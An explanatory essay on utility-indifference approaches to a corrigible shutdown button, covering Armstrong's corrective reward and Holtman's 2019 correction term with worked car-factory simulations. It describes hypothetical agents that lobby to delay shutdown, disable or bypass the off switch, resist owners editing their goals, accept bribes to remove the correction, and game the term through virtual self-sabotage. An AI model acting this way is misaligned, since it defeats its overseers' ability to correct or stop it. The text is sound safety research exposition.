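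Suppose the wristband robot's reward R covers only the penalties for wrong wristbands and for inspecting an ID, and R′ adds the reward for drinks. The reward switches from R to R′ after the robot has dealt with the wristband and any human check is over. If the attendee has a wristband at that point, the robot expects to earn 1 more under R′ than under R, so the corrective reward C is −1. If the attendee has none, the robot will serve no drink, so C is 0.

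The penalty for a wristband thus equals the reward for serving the drink, so the robot gains nothing from false wristbands. With a person who looks mature, the robot expects −1/300 from giving a wristband, −2/300 from withholding one and −1 from inspecting the ID. With a person who looks immature, the first two values are swapped. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look mature. It then serves everyone who has one, since it has already incurred the penalty and each drink still earns a reward of 1. This requires neither a default policy nor a pair of rare events that determine who has a wristband.

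### The bet against the press

The betting defect arose because Soares and colleagues calculated the compensation conditional on nobody pressing the button. Armstrong's 2015 rule still had a similar condition, that the signal is blocked, but a random device did the blocking.

The corrective reward has no such condition. V*(R, h) is the value of carrying on with R from the actual history, including any bad luck and the button press. In the earlier choice between a safe 10 and a gamble on 20, an arm presses the button after a loss. Carrying on with R is then worth 0, so the compensation restores only 0. The gamble is worth its true expected value of 6 with or without the arm, and the agent takes the safe 10. The agent also has no reason to block a press that follows good news, because the compensation then restores the full value of the win.

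This repairs the defect that Soares and colleagues had thought easier to fix, roughly as they suggested, by replacing a conditional expectation with a counterfactual one. But Theorem 17 doesn't prove that the repair works for a real shutdown button, because it assumes that the goal changes at time t whatever the agent does. People may press a real button at any moment or never, and the agent can influence when they do. The result plausibly extends to this case, since the cancellation means that the agent expects V*(R, h) from history h whether or not its goal changes there. A proof would also have to cover every later chance of a press.

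### Why the agent may delete the correction

An agent that is indifferent to a change of goal is also indifferent to losing the mechanism that changes it. In Armstrong's extreme case, the agent could delete itself and hand control to a sub-agent that maximises R forever. Suppose R is worth 10 to the agent at the moment of change. R′ will be worth 8 if the agent switches goals properly, but only 1 if a sub-agent carries on with R. The corrective reward is 10 − 8 = 2 if the agent switches and 10 − 1 = 9 if the sub-agent takes over, so the agent scores 10 either way.

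Accounts differed on whether the 2015 version had this weakness. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's technique avoided a flaw in their own design, which failed to preserve shutdown behaviour. Armstrong was less confident. In a footnote, he said the main issues were that the agent might have no motive to preserve its value-updating machinery and might create sub-agents without it. He suggested that a small tweak might help.

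The first version of *'Indifference' methods* supplies a tweak. It shrinks the part of the payment that cancels R′ by a small fraction ε:

C_ε = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) · V(R′, π_A, h).

The agent now keeps a share ε of whatever it will earn under R′. With ε = 0.01, a proper switch in the example is worth 10 + 0.08 = 10.08 and the defiant sub-agent is worth 10 + 0.01 = 10.01, so the agent prefers the proper switch.

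Armstrong proved that with this remedy, if two policies are equally good for R, any positive ε makes the agent prefer the one that serves R′ better. If ε is zero, the agent is indifferent between them, and if ε is negative, it prefers the one that serves R′ worse. Armstrong also proved that for any given R and R′, there is a positive ε small enough that the agent still acts optimally for R until the change. This is because the model has finitely many policies, so the best ones for R beat all the others by at least some fixed margin, which a small enough bonus cannot overcome.

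But no single ε works for every pair of rewards. For any fixed ε, one action could yield ε/2 under R while another yields 1 under R′. The agent would take the second for its bonus of ε, although a pure R-maximiser would take the first. The builders would need to know the margins in advance to choose ε, and the fourth version describes this only as a likely remedy.

A deeper problem is that the proof of stability covers only choices that tie on normal utility. On the building site described earlier, machines that obey the shutdown button give the agent a normal utility of 9.99 and a shutdown score of 0, while machines that ignore it give 10 and −1,000. If the switch to the shutdown goal is certain to come, the corrected agent values obedient machines at 9.99 and disobedient ones at 10 − 1,000ε, so it builds obedient machines only if ε is above 0.00001. But any such ε makes it give up some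 normal utility, so it no longer acts optimally for R before the change. If ε is small enough for the agent to act optimally for R, it builds the machines that ignore the button.

The tension between preserving shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursuing the normal goal remains, but a designer can now state the compromise as a number, ε. This is the rate at which the agent may trade normal work for a better result after the change. To choose ε well, the designer needs some idea of how the two rewards compare in situations nobody has foreseen. The designer also still has to write R′ correctly.

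### Several changes and several agents

People are unlikely to get an agent's goals right in two tries, so one change at one fixed time is not enough. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, a post whose formalism he developed with Henrik Åslund, allows a change at every step and any number of agents. On each turn, all the agents see the settings of a group of switches, and a fixed table assigns each agent a reward function for every combination of settings. Whenever the settings change, each agent receives

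C = E[old reward | h, best policies for the old rewards] − E[new reward | h, best policies for the new rewards].

As a result, every agent acts, on every turn, as if the current reward functions would never change again. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where there is no future to compensate for, so an agent acts for its current reward. Now suppose the claim holds from some turn onwards. If the settings change on that turn, the agent's expected future reward changes too, and the corrective reward cancels the difference. One turn earlier, the agent therefore expects exactly what it would get if its current reward function lasted forever, so the claim holds there too.

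This closes much of the gap in Theorem 17. The argument doesn't require the switches to be unriggable, so it covers a button that people press at any time in response to what the agent does. Holtman's correction term, which he published the same year, belongs to the same family of methods. But people can choose only among reward functions that someone has already put in the table.

The extension to several agents addresses a failure of ordinary indifference. In one example, two self-driving cars are training on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the lost reward, because they don't want it to learn to avoid ice that the real track won't have. Car 2 learns to force Car 1 onto the ice. Car 1 loses no reward when its controllers brake it, so it doesn't try to stay off the ice, and Car 2 wins. After a while,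 Car 1 learns to force Car 2 onto the ice too.

Suppose Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning, which rises to certainty if the controllers brake Car 1. Under the new rule, when the controllers brake Car 1, it receives 0.6 in reward for its lost chance and Car 2 loses 0.6 for the chance it gained, so neither car benefits from forcing the other onto the ice to get it braked. The formula cancels only the effect of the braking, so if the ice alone would slow Car 1, Car 2 would keep that part of its advantage.

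The calculation is demanding because each agent must work out the best policies for all of them, both under the current rewards and under rewards that no longer apply. Armstrong leaves open what "best" means when several agents respond to one another, and he notes that any answer includes a theory of what would happen if they acted differently. In the comments, a reader named Davidmanheim objected that the payments depend on knowing a great deal about every agent, so agents that join the system later could break the indifference of those already in it. Armstrong had earlier told him that mutual indifference has to be specifically designed for, which tends to support the objection. The objection also matters for the requirement about sub-agents, since any machine that an agent builds joins the system later too.

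Even a perfectly balanced corrective reward only removes the agent's motives for interfering with the change. Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect its off switch and may dismantle it for raw materials, so builders need other safeguards. In the conclusion of *'Indifference' methods*, he hoped that further research would go beyond indifference to corrigibility, by which he meant an agent actively helping people guide it towards better rewards, rather than "just being indifferent at key moments".

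## How does Holtman's 2019 design remove the motive to delay or hasten the button?

In August 2019, Holtman addressed the shutdown button in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which he revised in April 2020. He kept the indifference approach, and his agent's compensation is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward. But he put the agent in a small simulated world where people can press the button at any time and the agent can influence when they do, and he wrote a program that computes what the agent would do there.

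### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars. At first people prefer petrol cars, which cost less because they need no battery pack. Over time they discover the disadvantages of petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that tells the agent to stop making them. The normal goal, R_N, gives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The goal after the press, R_S, gives −2 for each petrol car and still 1 for each electric car. Holtman suggests thinking of the press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and of the rewards as profit margins.

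The agent can also lobby, which Holtman uses to mean making people press the button earlier or later than they otherwise would. In a time step spent lobbying, the agent makes 9 petrol cars instead of 10. Its lobbying power is the number of time steps by which this moves the button press. That number represents how clever the agent is, how many loopholes remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist lobbying.

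Holtman simulated what a superintelligent agent would do in this world, which is easier than it sounds because the agent doesn't learn. It predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, then picks the actions with the highest total reward, using a discount factor of 0.9. All the simulations in the paper run in under two seconds on a single processor core. Holtman released the code and said an independent rewrite would be a valuable check on his results.

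### What the agent does without a correction

Before the button press, the agent earns a reward of 20 for each step without lobbying. Afterward, it can earn at most 10 per step, by building electric cars. Each step of delay therefore gains it 10, while lobbying for a step reduces its reward by only 2, the value of one petrol car.

Suppose the lobbying power is 0.5, so each step of lobbying delays the button press by half a step. An agent that lobbies at every step delays the press from step 6 to step 12. Ignoring the discount, it earns 12 × 18 + 13 × 10 = 346 over the life of the factory. An agent that works honestly earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310.

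In the simulator, the agent lobbied to delay the button press at every nonzero level of persuasive power Holtman tried, starting from 0.1. At powers of 1.5 and above, people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime. At a power of 5, the agent needed to lobby in only one step out of five to prevent the press. When people did press the button, the agent obeyed and switched to electric cars. It therefore met the first of the 2015 requirements, but its lobbying violated the second.

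One remedy is to tune the rewards. With the lobbying power at 0.6, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5. At a reward of 2, ten electric cars after the press earn as much as ten petrol cars before it, and the agent didn't lobby. It lobbied for a later press at rewards of 1.5 and below, and for an earlier one at 2.5 and above.

As in the 2015 model, values close enough to the balance would also remove the motive. If a lobbying step moves the button press by one time step, the agent gains from it only when the reward differs from 2 by more than 0.2 (again ignoring the discount). If it moves the press by five steps, that margin shrinks to 0.04.

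Someone would have to set this compensation figure before switching the agent on, because if people waited until they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about it. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, in which the agent itself calculates the right compensation when someone presses the button.

### The correction term

Holtman's agent receives the normal reward R′_N before the press and the reward R_S after it. In the first step after the press it also receives, once, the correction term

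f_c(x) = V(R′_N, x) − V(R_S, x).

Here x is the actual state of the world when people press the button, and the two values are what an agent pursuing R′_N and an agent pursuing R_S would expect from that state. R′_N is R_N plus an extra term, which is zero in the lobbying simulations.

In the factory, 19 steps remain after the button press. An agent that went on making petrol cars under the normal goal would expect 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 173.0. An agent making electric cars under R_S expects half of that, 86.5. The correction term is therefore 173.0 − 86.5 = 86.5. Adding this to the 86.5 the agent expects from electric cars gives the button press a value of 173.0, the same as continuing to make petrol cars under the normal goal.

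As in the 2015 term, the first part compensates the agent for the normal reward it loses when the button is pressed, and the second cancels the reward that follows the press. With only the first part, the press would be worth 173.0 + 86.5 = 259.5, so the agent would lobby to hasten it. The agent would lobby to delay the press if it had only the second part, because the press would then be worth nothing.

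With both parts in place, an agent that spends a step lobbying before the button press gains nothing and builds one fewer car. Holtman's formal proof makes this idea exact. After the press, f_c is fixed, like the earlier corrections, so the agent still obeys the button.

In the simulations, the corrected agent also never lobbied, whether its lobbying power was 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5. It built petrol cars for six steps, people pressed the button, and it built electric cars for the remaining 19. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, repeated the comparison at eight powers from 0 to 5 with the same result, although in a second, more complicated factory some lobbying reappeared at intermediate powers.

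Roughly speaking, the corrected agent plans as if the button would stay unpressed, though this description fails in some corner cases. Holtman warns that it isn't quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button. Its calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some corner cases that prediction affects what it does.

In the comments under his LessWrong post announcing the paper, Holtman pointed out that the correction also has a side effect when the agent notices that people may be planning to press the button. The agent has no motive to find out which values or emotions lie behind the plan, because it gains nothing from using that knowledge to stop or delay them.

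### Where the 2015 term goes wrong

Holtman also rebuilt the correction term of Soares and colleagues in his simulator, mainly to check that the program would reproduce the failures they had predicted. Their model has only two actions, so he had to interpret the first, a₁, for a run of 25 steps, and took it to be the last action before the button press. Computing the term then means going back to the state before that action and calculating what the agent could expect under R_N if it took the action and nobody pressed the button.

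In the factory, however, the agent can be certain that people are about to press the button. The condition "not pressed" then has probability zero, which makes the term undefined. Armstrong had avoided this division by zero in 2010 with his quantum event. Holtman had the simulator use zero wherever the term was undefined, and the agent lobbied for delay at every power he tested. He noted that no other constant would restore the balance either.

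This failure depends on perfect foresight. An agent that always assigns a nonzero probability to nobody pressing the button never divides by zero, but it still has the betting defect.

Holtman next removed both conditions, so the term compared the expected rewards under R_N and R_S given only the last action. The agent behaved much better. It didn't lobby at powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but at 1 and above it lobbied for an earlier press.

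This happens because the term still goes back one step and counts the last action again. Suppose that action was lobbying for an earlier press, and it also produced nine petrol cars. Each car is worth 2 under R_N and −2 under R_S. Subtracting R_S from R_N gives 4 per car, so the agent collects an unintended bonus of 36 when people press the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one more step for the bonus reduces its value by 3.6, while a lobbying step loses the agent only 2. Hastening the press is therefore worthwhile if one lobbying step can bring it forward by a full time step.

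Holtman's own term avoids both faults because it starts from the state of the world when the button is pressed, after the last action is over, and doesn't depend on a condition that might have probability zero.

### The gamble with the arm

The simulator also contains a version of the 2015 example with the coin and the mechanical arm. At step 3, the agent can build the arm and then gamble. If it wins, it produces 20 petrol cars in that step instead of 10. If it loses, it produces none and the arm presses the button. Building the arm uses no resources, and Holtman switched lobbying off to keep the results clear.

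| Chance of winning | Agent without a correction | Agent with the 2015 term | Agent with f_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The uncorrected agent is cautious because a loss also brings the button press forward by three steps. Each of those steps would earn 10 less, or 24.4 in total after discounting. A win is worth 40 and a safe step 20, so gambling is better than playing safe only if the chance of winning is above about 0.69. The agent with the 2015 term gambles however low that chance is.

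The agent with f_c judges the bet without regard to the button press, as an agent with Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward would. It values the bet at 40 times the chance of winning, so it prefers the bet to the safe 20 only when that chance is above one half. Holtman's term therefore fixes the betting defect, in that the agent no longer values a bad bet as a good one.

The design does not guarantee the third requirement, that the agent should not cause a press. When the chance is exactly 0.5, the agent may gamble with the arm attached, and when the chance is higher, it always does. If the agent loses, the factory switches to electric cars three steps before people would have decided to press the button. Holtman acknowledges that this violates the requirement.

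His remedy is to make building the arm use up resources. In a richer world, the agent could probably place the same bet without the arm, and an agent indifferent to the press would then leave it out. This works only when the bet and the arm can be separated. If they can't be, and the bet has a 0.7 chance of winning, the bet is worth 28 and the safe step 20, so the agent would be deterred only if building the arm meant giving up four petrol cars.

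The agent may also take more risks than its owners would like, whether or not a bet involves the button. In Holtman's example, the agent accepts a bet with a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling car production, even though losing would reduce production to zero and most people would also value predictable production. He suggests that a more complex agent could account for this preference and still be corrigible.

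### Reasons to touch the button that come from the normal goal

The correction cancels only the effect of switching goals. If the normal goal gives the agent a reason to press or disable the button, such as needing the spare parts inside it, that reason remains.

Holtman tested this by letting the agent press the button or permanently disable it at step 3 while still building cars. When either action reduced that step's output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When output stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. When output rose by 1%, the agent always pressed or disabled it. One per cent of a step's output is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2, so a very small gain is enough for an indifferent agent to disable its off switch.

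To meet the second and third requirements, Holtman relies on engineering as well as the correction term. The builders should ensure that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources. Because the agent gains nothing from the change of goal and could use those resources to build cars, it will normally leave the button alone. Holtman considers this resource requirement typically not very difficult to arrange.

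In Holtman's example, a remote centre run by people keeps sending the agent permission to go on using R_N, signed with a secret cryptographic key. A process inside the agent's computer checks the messages and treats the button as pressed if they stop. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or attacking the centre to steal the key, both of which can be made very difficult. Holtman would also add a safety zone around the computer and the receiver, with a negative reward as soon as any object enters it, but he accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

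This arrangement makes the button much harder to disable than to press, since anything that interrupts the messages counts as a press. Holtman accepts this imbalance because he thinks that, for most agents, an attack that made the agent silently disable the button would be more dangerous than one that pressed it. He also warns that a clever attacker might create conditions in which R_N rewards tampering with the button, but he treats such attacks as outside the paper's scope.

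Soares and colleagues had argued against restraining an agent that wants to resist its creators. That objection applies less to Holtman's physical barriers, because the change of goal gives his agent no motive to resist, and a small loss from tampering is enough to make an indifferent agent leave the button alone. But the barriers work only while the agent would lose more by tampering than it would gain under R_N, and a designer who does not fully trust R_N can't be sure how large that gain might become.

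In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter objected that an agent indifferent to the button could still influence people into giving it more reward by other means. Holtman agreed. His agent might, for example, start a hobby club where people enjoy building petrol engines that end up in its cars. He thought this influence harmless, but the correction term wouldn't discourage a harmful one either. The term is meant to keep the agent from resisting when people notice such behaviour and decide to correct it.

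## What does the 2019 proof establish, and what does it assume?

The simulations show how the agent behaves in a few small factories. Holtman also proved that the correction term works in every world that meets three conditions. His proof covers an agent whose goal can be rewritten or destroyed, a possibility the 2015 formal model left out.

### A reward function that the world can change

In the 2015 model of Soares and colleagues, the utility function sits outside the world, and no action or event can alter it. Holtman calls such a goal Platonic. An agent with a Platonic goal uses no resources to protect it, because nothing can threaten it. He argues that this partly explains why the agent in that model showed no motive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

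Holtman's model puts the reward function inside the world, where it can be tampered with like a file on a computer. He writes a state of the world as rx, where r is the agent's current reward function and x is everything else, including the people, the button and the machines. The next state is sy, and if s differs from r, something has changed the agent's goal. The model treats the change the same way whether the agent, a person or an accident caused it.

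The agent chooses its action by

π*(rx) = the action a that maximises Σ p(rx, a, sy) · (r(rx, sy) + γV(r, sy)),

and the value function is

V(r_c, rx) = Σ p(rx, π*(rx), sy) · (r_c(rx, sy) + γV(r_c, sy)).

Both sums run over the possible next states sy. V uses two reward functions. The one in the state, r, determines what the agent will do, and r_c scores the resulting future. A stamp collector that considers becoming a bottle-cap collector therefore predicts a future spent collecting caps, and counts the stamps in it. In this notation, the two values in the correction term are V(R′_N, R′_N x) and V(R_S, R_S x). Each is the score an agent would expect if the same reward function determined its actions and scored the future.

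The idea of judging the future by the present goal comes from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. An agent that scores each future by whatever utility function it will hold at the time makes the change. An agent that ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour is indifferent to it, and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it foresees the effect and still scores the future by its present utility function. A realistic chess program does not use the bug, because its later self would then stop trying to win.

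"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) defines a realistic agent as one that anticipates how modifying itself will change its behavior and judges the results by its current goal. The paper proves that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original goal. It also notes that the agent will resist its designers' corrections. Holtman's agents are realistic in this sense, and he planned to use their resistance by making the response to the stop button part of the goal they protect.

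### The equivalence theorem

Let R be the full reward function, which combines R′_N, R_S and the correction term f_c. Holtman proved two statements about an agent that holds R:

- As long as nobody has pressed the button, π*(Rx) = π*(R′_N x).
- Once someone has pressed it, π*(Rx) = π*(R_S x).

Before the button press, the agent acts exactly as an agent with only the reward function R′_N would, and after the press it acts exactly as an agent with only R_S would. R′_N does not depend on the button, so an agent with only R′_N earns 2 for each petrol car whether or not anyone has pressed it.

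These are claims about identical actions, but the two agents might choose differently when several actions are equally good. Holtman therefore has the agent break ties by picking an action that leaves the reward function unchanged, if there is one. It settles any remaining tie by a fixed method, such as taking the shortest command and then going by alphabetical order.

### The three constraints

The theorem holds in worlds that satisfy these conditions:

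- **C1.** Whichever of R, R′_N and R_S the agent holds, its best action is certain to leave the reward function untouched.
- **C2.** Each reward function gives the same number for the same events, whichever of the three the agent holds.
- **C3.** The rest of the world responds in the same way to the same action, whichever of the three the agent holds.

C1 covers outside threats as well as the agent's own tampering. If something in the world might corrupt the reward function, the agent's best action has to include stopping it. C2 is easy to satisfy, and all the reward functions in the paper satisfy it. A reward function that gave extra reward to agents holding R_S, for example, would violate it. C3 requires that the physics of the world not depend on which reward function is stored in the agent's memory, though people may respond to the actions that the reward function leads the agent to take.

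Everitt and colleagues made an assumption much like C2 and C3. In their model, neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor any utility function may depend on which modifications the agent has made.

### The proof

The argument starts after the press and works back to the time before it.

From a state some time after the press onward, R always gives the same reward as R_S. Holtman writes out the agent's full calculation as one formula of probabilities and rewards. C1 lets him delete every branch in which the reward function changes, because the agent's best actions never lead there. C3 lets him replace each probability for a world containing an R agent with the one for a world containing an R_S agent, and C2 lets him do the same with the rewards. The result is the formula that an R_S agent would use, so both agents choose the same action and V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x).

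In the step just after the press, the agent also receives f_c. This is a fixed amount by then, so the agent again acts as an R_S agent would, but it does affect the value of the state:

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) = V(R′_N, R′_N x).

This line is the central step of the proof. At the moment of the button press, the R agent's prospects have exactly the same value as an R′_N agent's would in the same situation.

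For a state before the press, Holtman expands the calculation forwards along every possible future, stopping wherever someone presses the button. Up to that point, R equals R′_N, so he can swap one for the other as before. At each press, he replaces the term V(R, Rx) with V(R′_N, R′_N x). The result is the complete calculation of an R′_N agent, so the R agent acts like one. This works whenever the press occurs, and futures without a press have no such term to replace.

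We can check this with the car factory. In the last step before the press, 20 steps remain. The agent earns 20 in that step and then reaches the press, which is worth 173.0, so its value is 20 + 0.9 × 173.0 = 175.7. A factory that made petrol cars under the normal goal for all 20 steps would also be worth 175.7.

Armstrong's proof for repeated changes of goal, published the same year, also works backwards from the end. Holtman's proof doesn't need a last step, and it uses C1 to deal with the danger that the agent's goal could in principle be lost along the way.

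### Does C1 assume what had to be shown?

The 2019 proof partly assumes that the agent preserves its shutdown behaviour. Under Requirement 4, the agent must make sure that its successors obey shutdown commands, and its most immediate successor is itself one step later. Assumption C1 is that the agent's best action never changes its reward function, so using the equivalence theorem as evidence that the agent preserves its shutdown behaviour would be circular.

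Holtman argues that some version of assumption C1 seems unavoidable. His example is the Unstoppable Weasel, an imagined animal like the one that shut down the Large Hadron Collider in 2016. It gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled, and nothing the agent does can keep it out. No agent can be corrigible in a world with such a creature, so any theorem about corrigibility has to exclude it. Holtman says that whether C1 holds in practice depends partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

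Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives C1 some support, since it shows that a realistic agent will not rewrite itself in a way that is worse by the standard of its current goal. But the theorem covers only changes the agent makes to itself, and it assumes the agent knows what those changes will do.

The Weasel justifies only part of C1. C1 also constrains the R′_N agent used for comparison, and Holtman counts an action as leaving the reward function untouched only if it would do so for every possible reward function, not just the one the agent holds. The R′_N agent's best action must therefore be one that would also have left R intact.

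Suppose the agent could issue a command that deletes the R_S part of its reward function and uses the freed memory to build one more petrol car. An R′_N agent has no R_S to lose, so it would issue the command and build the extra car. The command would damage R, so this world violates C1 and C3.

Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues involves this kind of choice, between requirement 4 and requirement 5. Holtman's theorem doesn't contradict theirs, because C1 excludes the worlds in which an agent would have to give something up to preserve its shutdown behaviour and a pure R′_N agent would not do so. The two requirements never conflict in the remaining worlds.

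What an R agent would do in the excluded worlds is a separate matter, and here Holtman's design differs from the one of 2015.

### Why the agent protects its shutdown goal

In the simulator, Holtman let the agent rewrite R_S. At step 3, the agent could change the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to some other value without losing any production. When the new value was 0.5, the agent was indifferent, since electric cars would still earn more and its later self would go on building them. When the new value was 1, 1.5 or 2, it refused. Similarly, it was indifferent to changes in R_N's reward for electric cars as long as petrol cars still earned more, and it refused any others.

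This may seem impossible at first, because the correction term is supposed to cancel whatever R_S contributes. The explanation lies in which agent the correction term describes. Call the rewritten reward function Q and its shutdown part Q_S. At the moment of the press, the agent's present reward function scores the future of a Q agent as

V(R, Qx) = V(R_S, Q_S x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

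The first term is what the Q agent will achieve, as measured by the original R_S. The last term is what an agent with an intact R_S would have achieved. If nobody has changed R, the two terms cancel. If someone has changed it in a way that affects behaviour, the first term is smaller than the last, and the agent counts the difference as a loss.

Suppose the rewritten agent in the factory keeps building petrol cars for the 19 steps after the press. Under the original R_S, those steps are worth −173.0. The total is then −173.0 + 173.0 − 86.5 = −86.5, compared with 173.0 for an unchanged agent. The rewrite therefore reduces the value of the press by 259.5.

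The 2015 term subtracts the value the agent expects after its own tampering. With the factory's numbers, the sum would be −173.0 + 173.0 − (−173.0) = 173.0, the same as if the agent had not tampered. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has the same weakness. Holtman's term is more robust because it compares the agent with an undamaged version of itself.

His formal proof compares two actions that are alike except that one alters R_S. It assumes that people might press the button and that the altered agent would also satisfy the constraints. The proof shows only that the agent prefers to keep R_S when altering it would bring no other benefit. If altering it would bring a benefit, the agent weighs that benefit against the expected loss, so the strength of the incentive to keep R_S depends on how likely a press is. If the chance of a press were only 1%, the expected loss in the example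 would be about 2.6, even before discounting, and two extra petrol cars would outweigh it.

This is still an improvement on the 2015 agent, which would give up its shutdown behaviour for any gain at all. But it applies only to damage to the reward function. Damage to x, the rest of the world, lowers by the same amount what the agent will achieve after the press and what an intact R_S agent would have achieved, so the two losses cancel again. Other machines are part of x, so sub-agents need separate treatment.

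A commenter on Holtman's announcement of the paper worried that a learned model might work out how to disable a corrigibility layer added to it afterwards. Holtman replied that his agent may be fully aware of ways to disable the layer, but that the modification that adds the layer also gives the agent a reason to keep it.

The agent defends R_S against everyone, including its owners. If they discover after starting the agent that they wrote R_S badly, it has the same motive to stop them from editing R_S as to stop a thief. They can change its behaviour without resistance only by pressing the button, which makes it follow the R_S they wrote in advance.

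### A bribe from the Cat

The incentive to protect R is finite, so a large enough reward can overcome it. Holtman tested this with the Bribal Cat, which appears just before step 3 and offers the agent new petrol cars for replacing f_c with zero. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. Its successor, which no longer had a correction term, then lobbied to delay the press.

Such a successor scores only slightly lower under the present reward function. It will still obey the button once people press it, so the only loss is the few petrol cars it doesn't build while lobbying. The change is serious for the people, because the agent is now working against them, but R has no term for that.

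To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any step in which the reward function changes. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the bribe needed rose by 5,000 cars. The agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Builders could raise the penalty further, but a large enough bribe would always exceed it.

A large penalty has drawbacks. The agent may divert a lot of resources to elaborate defences against very unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite hitting its computer. It also becomes easier to blackmail. For example, an attacker might threaten to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars. If the cars are worth 4 to the agent and the penalty is 10,000, it will hand them over if it thinks the attacker is more than 0.04% likely to carry out the threat.

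The Cat also affected the agent's behaviour before the Cat arrived. The agent could foresee that it would accept the bribe, and at some levels of lobbying power it began to lobby in steps 1 and 2, while f_c was still in place. It lobbied to put its successor in a position where the successor's behaviour would score well by the original reward function. A corrigible agent may therefore stop behaving corrigibly as soon as it expects to be corrupted.

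Holtman found it very encouraging that an agent facing a successful attack tries to limit the damage, as measured by its original goal. He suggested that builders could also reward the agent for raising an alarm. But he left open whether such behaviour would limit the damage in the best way, and whether a clever attacker could exploit it. He also had no theorem for these worlds. Without C1, the exact equality of actions fails, and one would have to prove something weaker, such as that the two agents act alike until one of them loses its reward function. After what he called a shallow search of the literature, he thought how to do this was still an open question.

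### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman discovered another failure because he could not complete his proof without C3. He asked whether an agent could gain by making C3 false, and found that it could.

The agent builds a device that reads the reward function in its computer and stops the production of electric cars if it finds R_S there. The device never acts in the real world, because the agent holds R even after the button is pressed. But the correction term subtracts V(R_S, R_S x), the value that an agent holding R_S would expect. The device would be triggered for such an agent, and the factory would produce little or nothing, so less is subtracted from the real agent's reward.

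If the device would stop production completely, the subtracted amount falls from 86.5 to 0, which raises the correction term from 86.5 to 173.0 and the value of the press from 173.0 to 259.5. The agent is then no longer indifferent to the press, and because later reward is discounted, it gains more from an earlier one. In the simulator, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman tested, from 0.6 to 1.5, behavior he called virtual self-sabotage.

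One remedy is to make the device impossible to build. An R agent and an R_S agent behave identically after the press, so the device would have to detect a difference inside the computer. Shielding and noise generators could hide that difference, with a penalty for anything that enters the area around them. Holtman was not satisfied with this because an agent with an imperfect understanding of physics might wrongly believe that a detector could work, and that belief alone would give it the motive.

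His preferred remedy changes the imagined world instead. The revised correction term is

f_cT(rx) = V^TN(R′_N, rx) − V^TS(R_S, rx).

The superscripts stand for two imaginary agents, TN and TS. When the TN agent finds R in its memory, it acts as if it had found R′_N. When the TS agent finds R, it acts as if it had found R_S. The imagined computer therefore contains R, just like the real one, so a device that looks for R_S would not find it. With this term, Holtman no longer needs C2 or C3, only CC1, which restates C1 for the R agent and the two imaginary ones. He proved the behaviour after the press in detail but omitted the argument for the behaviour before it, which he describes as similar to the earlier proof.

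The revision seems to have a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Holtman proved that the agent protects R_S only for the original f_c, which is always calculated for a hypothetical agent with an intact shutdown goal. The new term is calculated for a hypothetical agent with whatever reward function is actually in the computer. If that is Q, neither hypothetical agent finds R, so both follow Q. In the earlier example, where Q leads to petrol cars after the press, the sum becomes −173.0 + 173.0 − (−173.0) = 173.0, the same as for an unchanged agent and as under the 2015 term. Only the rule for ties would then stop the agent from rewriting its shutdown goal in this way, and any small gain would override that rule. CC1 excludes such a choice by assumption. If this reading of the definitions is right, builders have to choose between protection from self-sabotage and protection of R_S.

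### Which of the five requirements are proved?

The equivalence theorem covers only two of the five 2015 requirements, although Holtman writes that his agents satisfy all five. The statement about behaviour after the press establishes requirement 1, that the agent shuts down (or switches goals) when someone presses the button. The statement about behaviour before the press establishes requirement 5, except that the agent pursues R′_N rather than R_N. The two differ by a term that makes the agent look after the equipment it will need after a press.

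Requirements 2 and 3 are that the agent neither prevents nor causes a button press. The theorem shows only that the agent treats the button as an R′_N agent would. To satisfy the requirements, Holtman also relies on the physical safeguards described earlier and on the assumption that R_N gives the agent no reason to interfere with the button.

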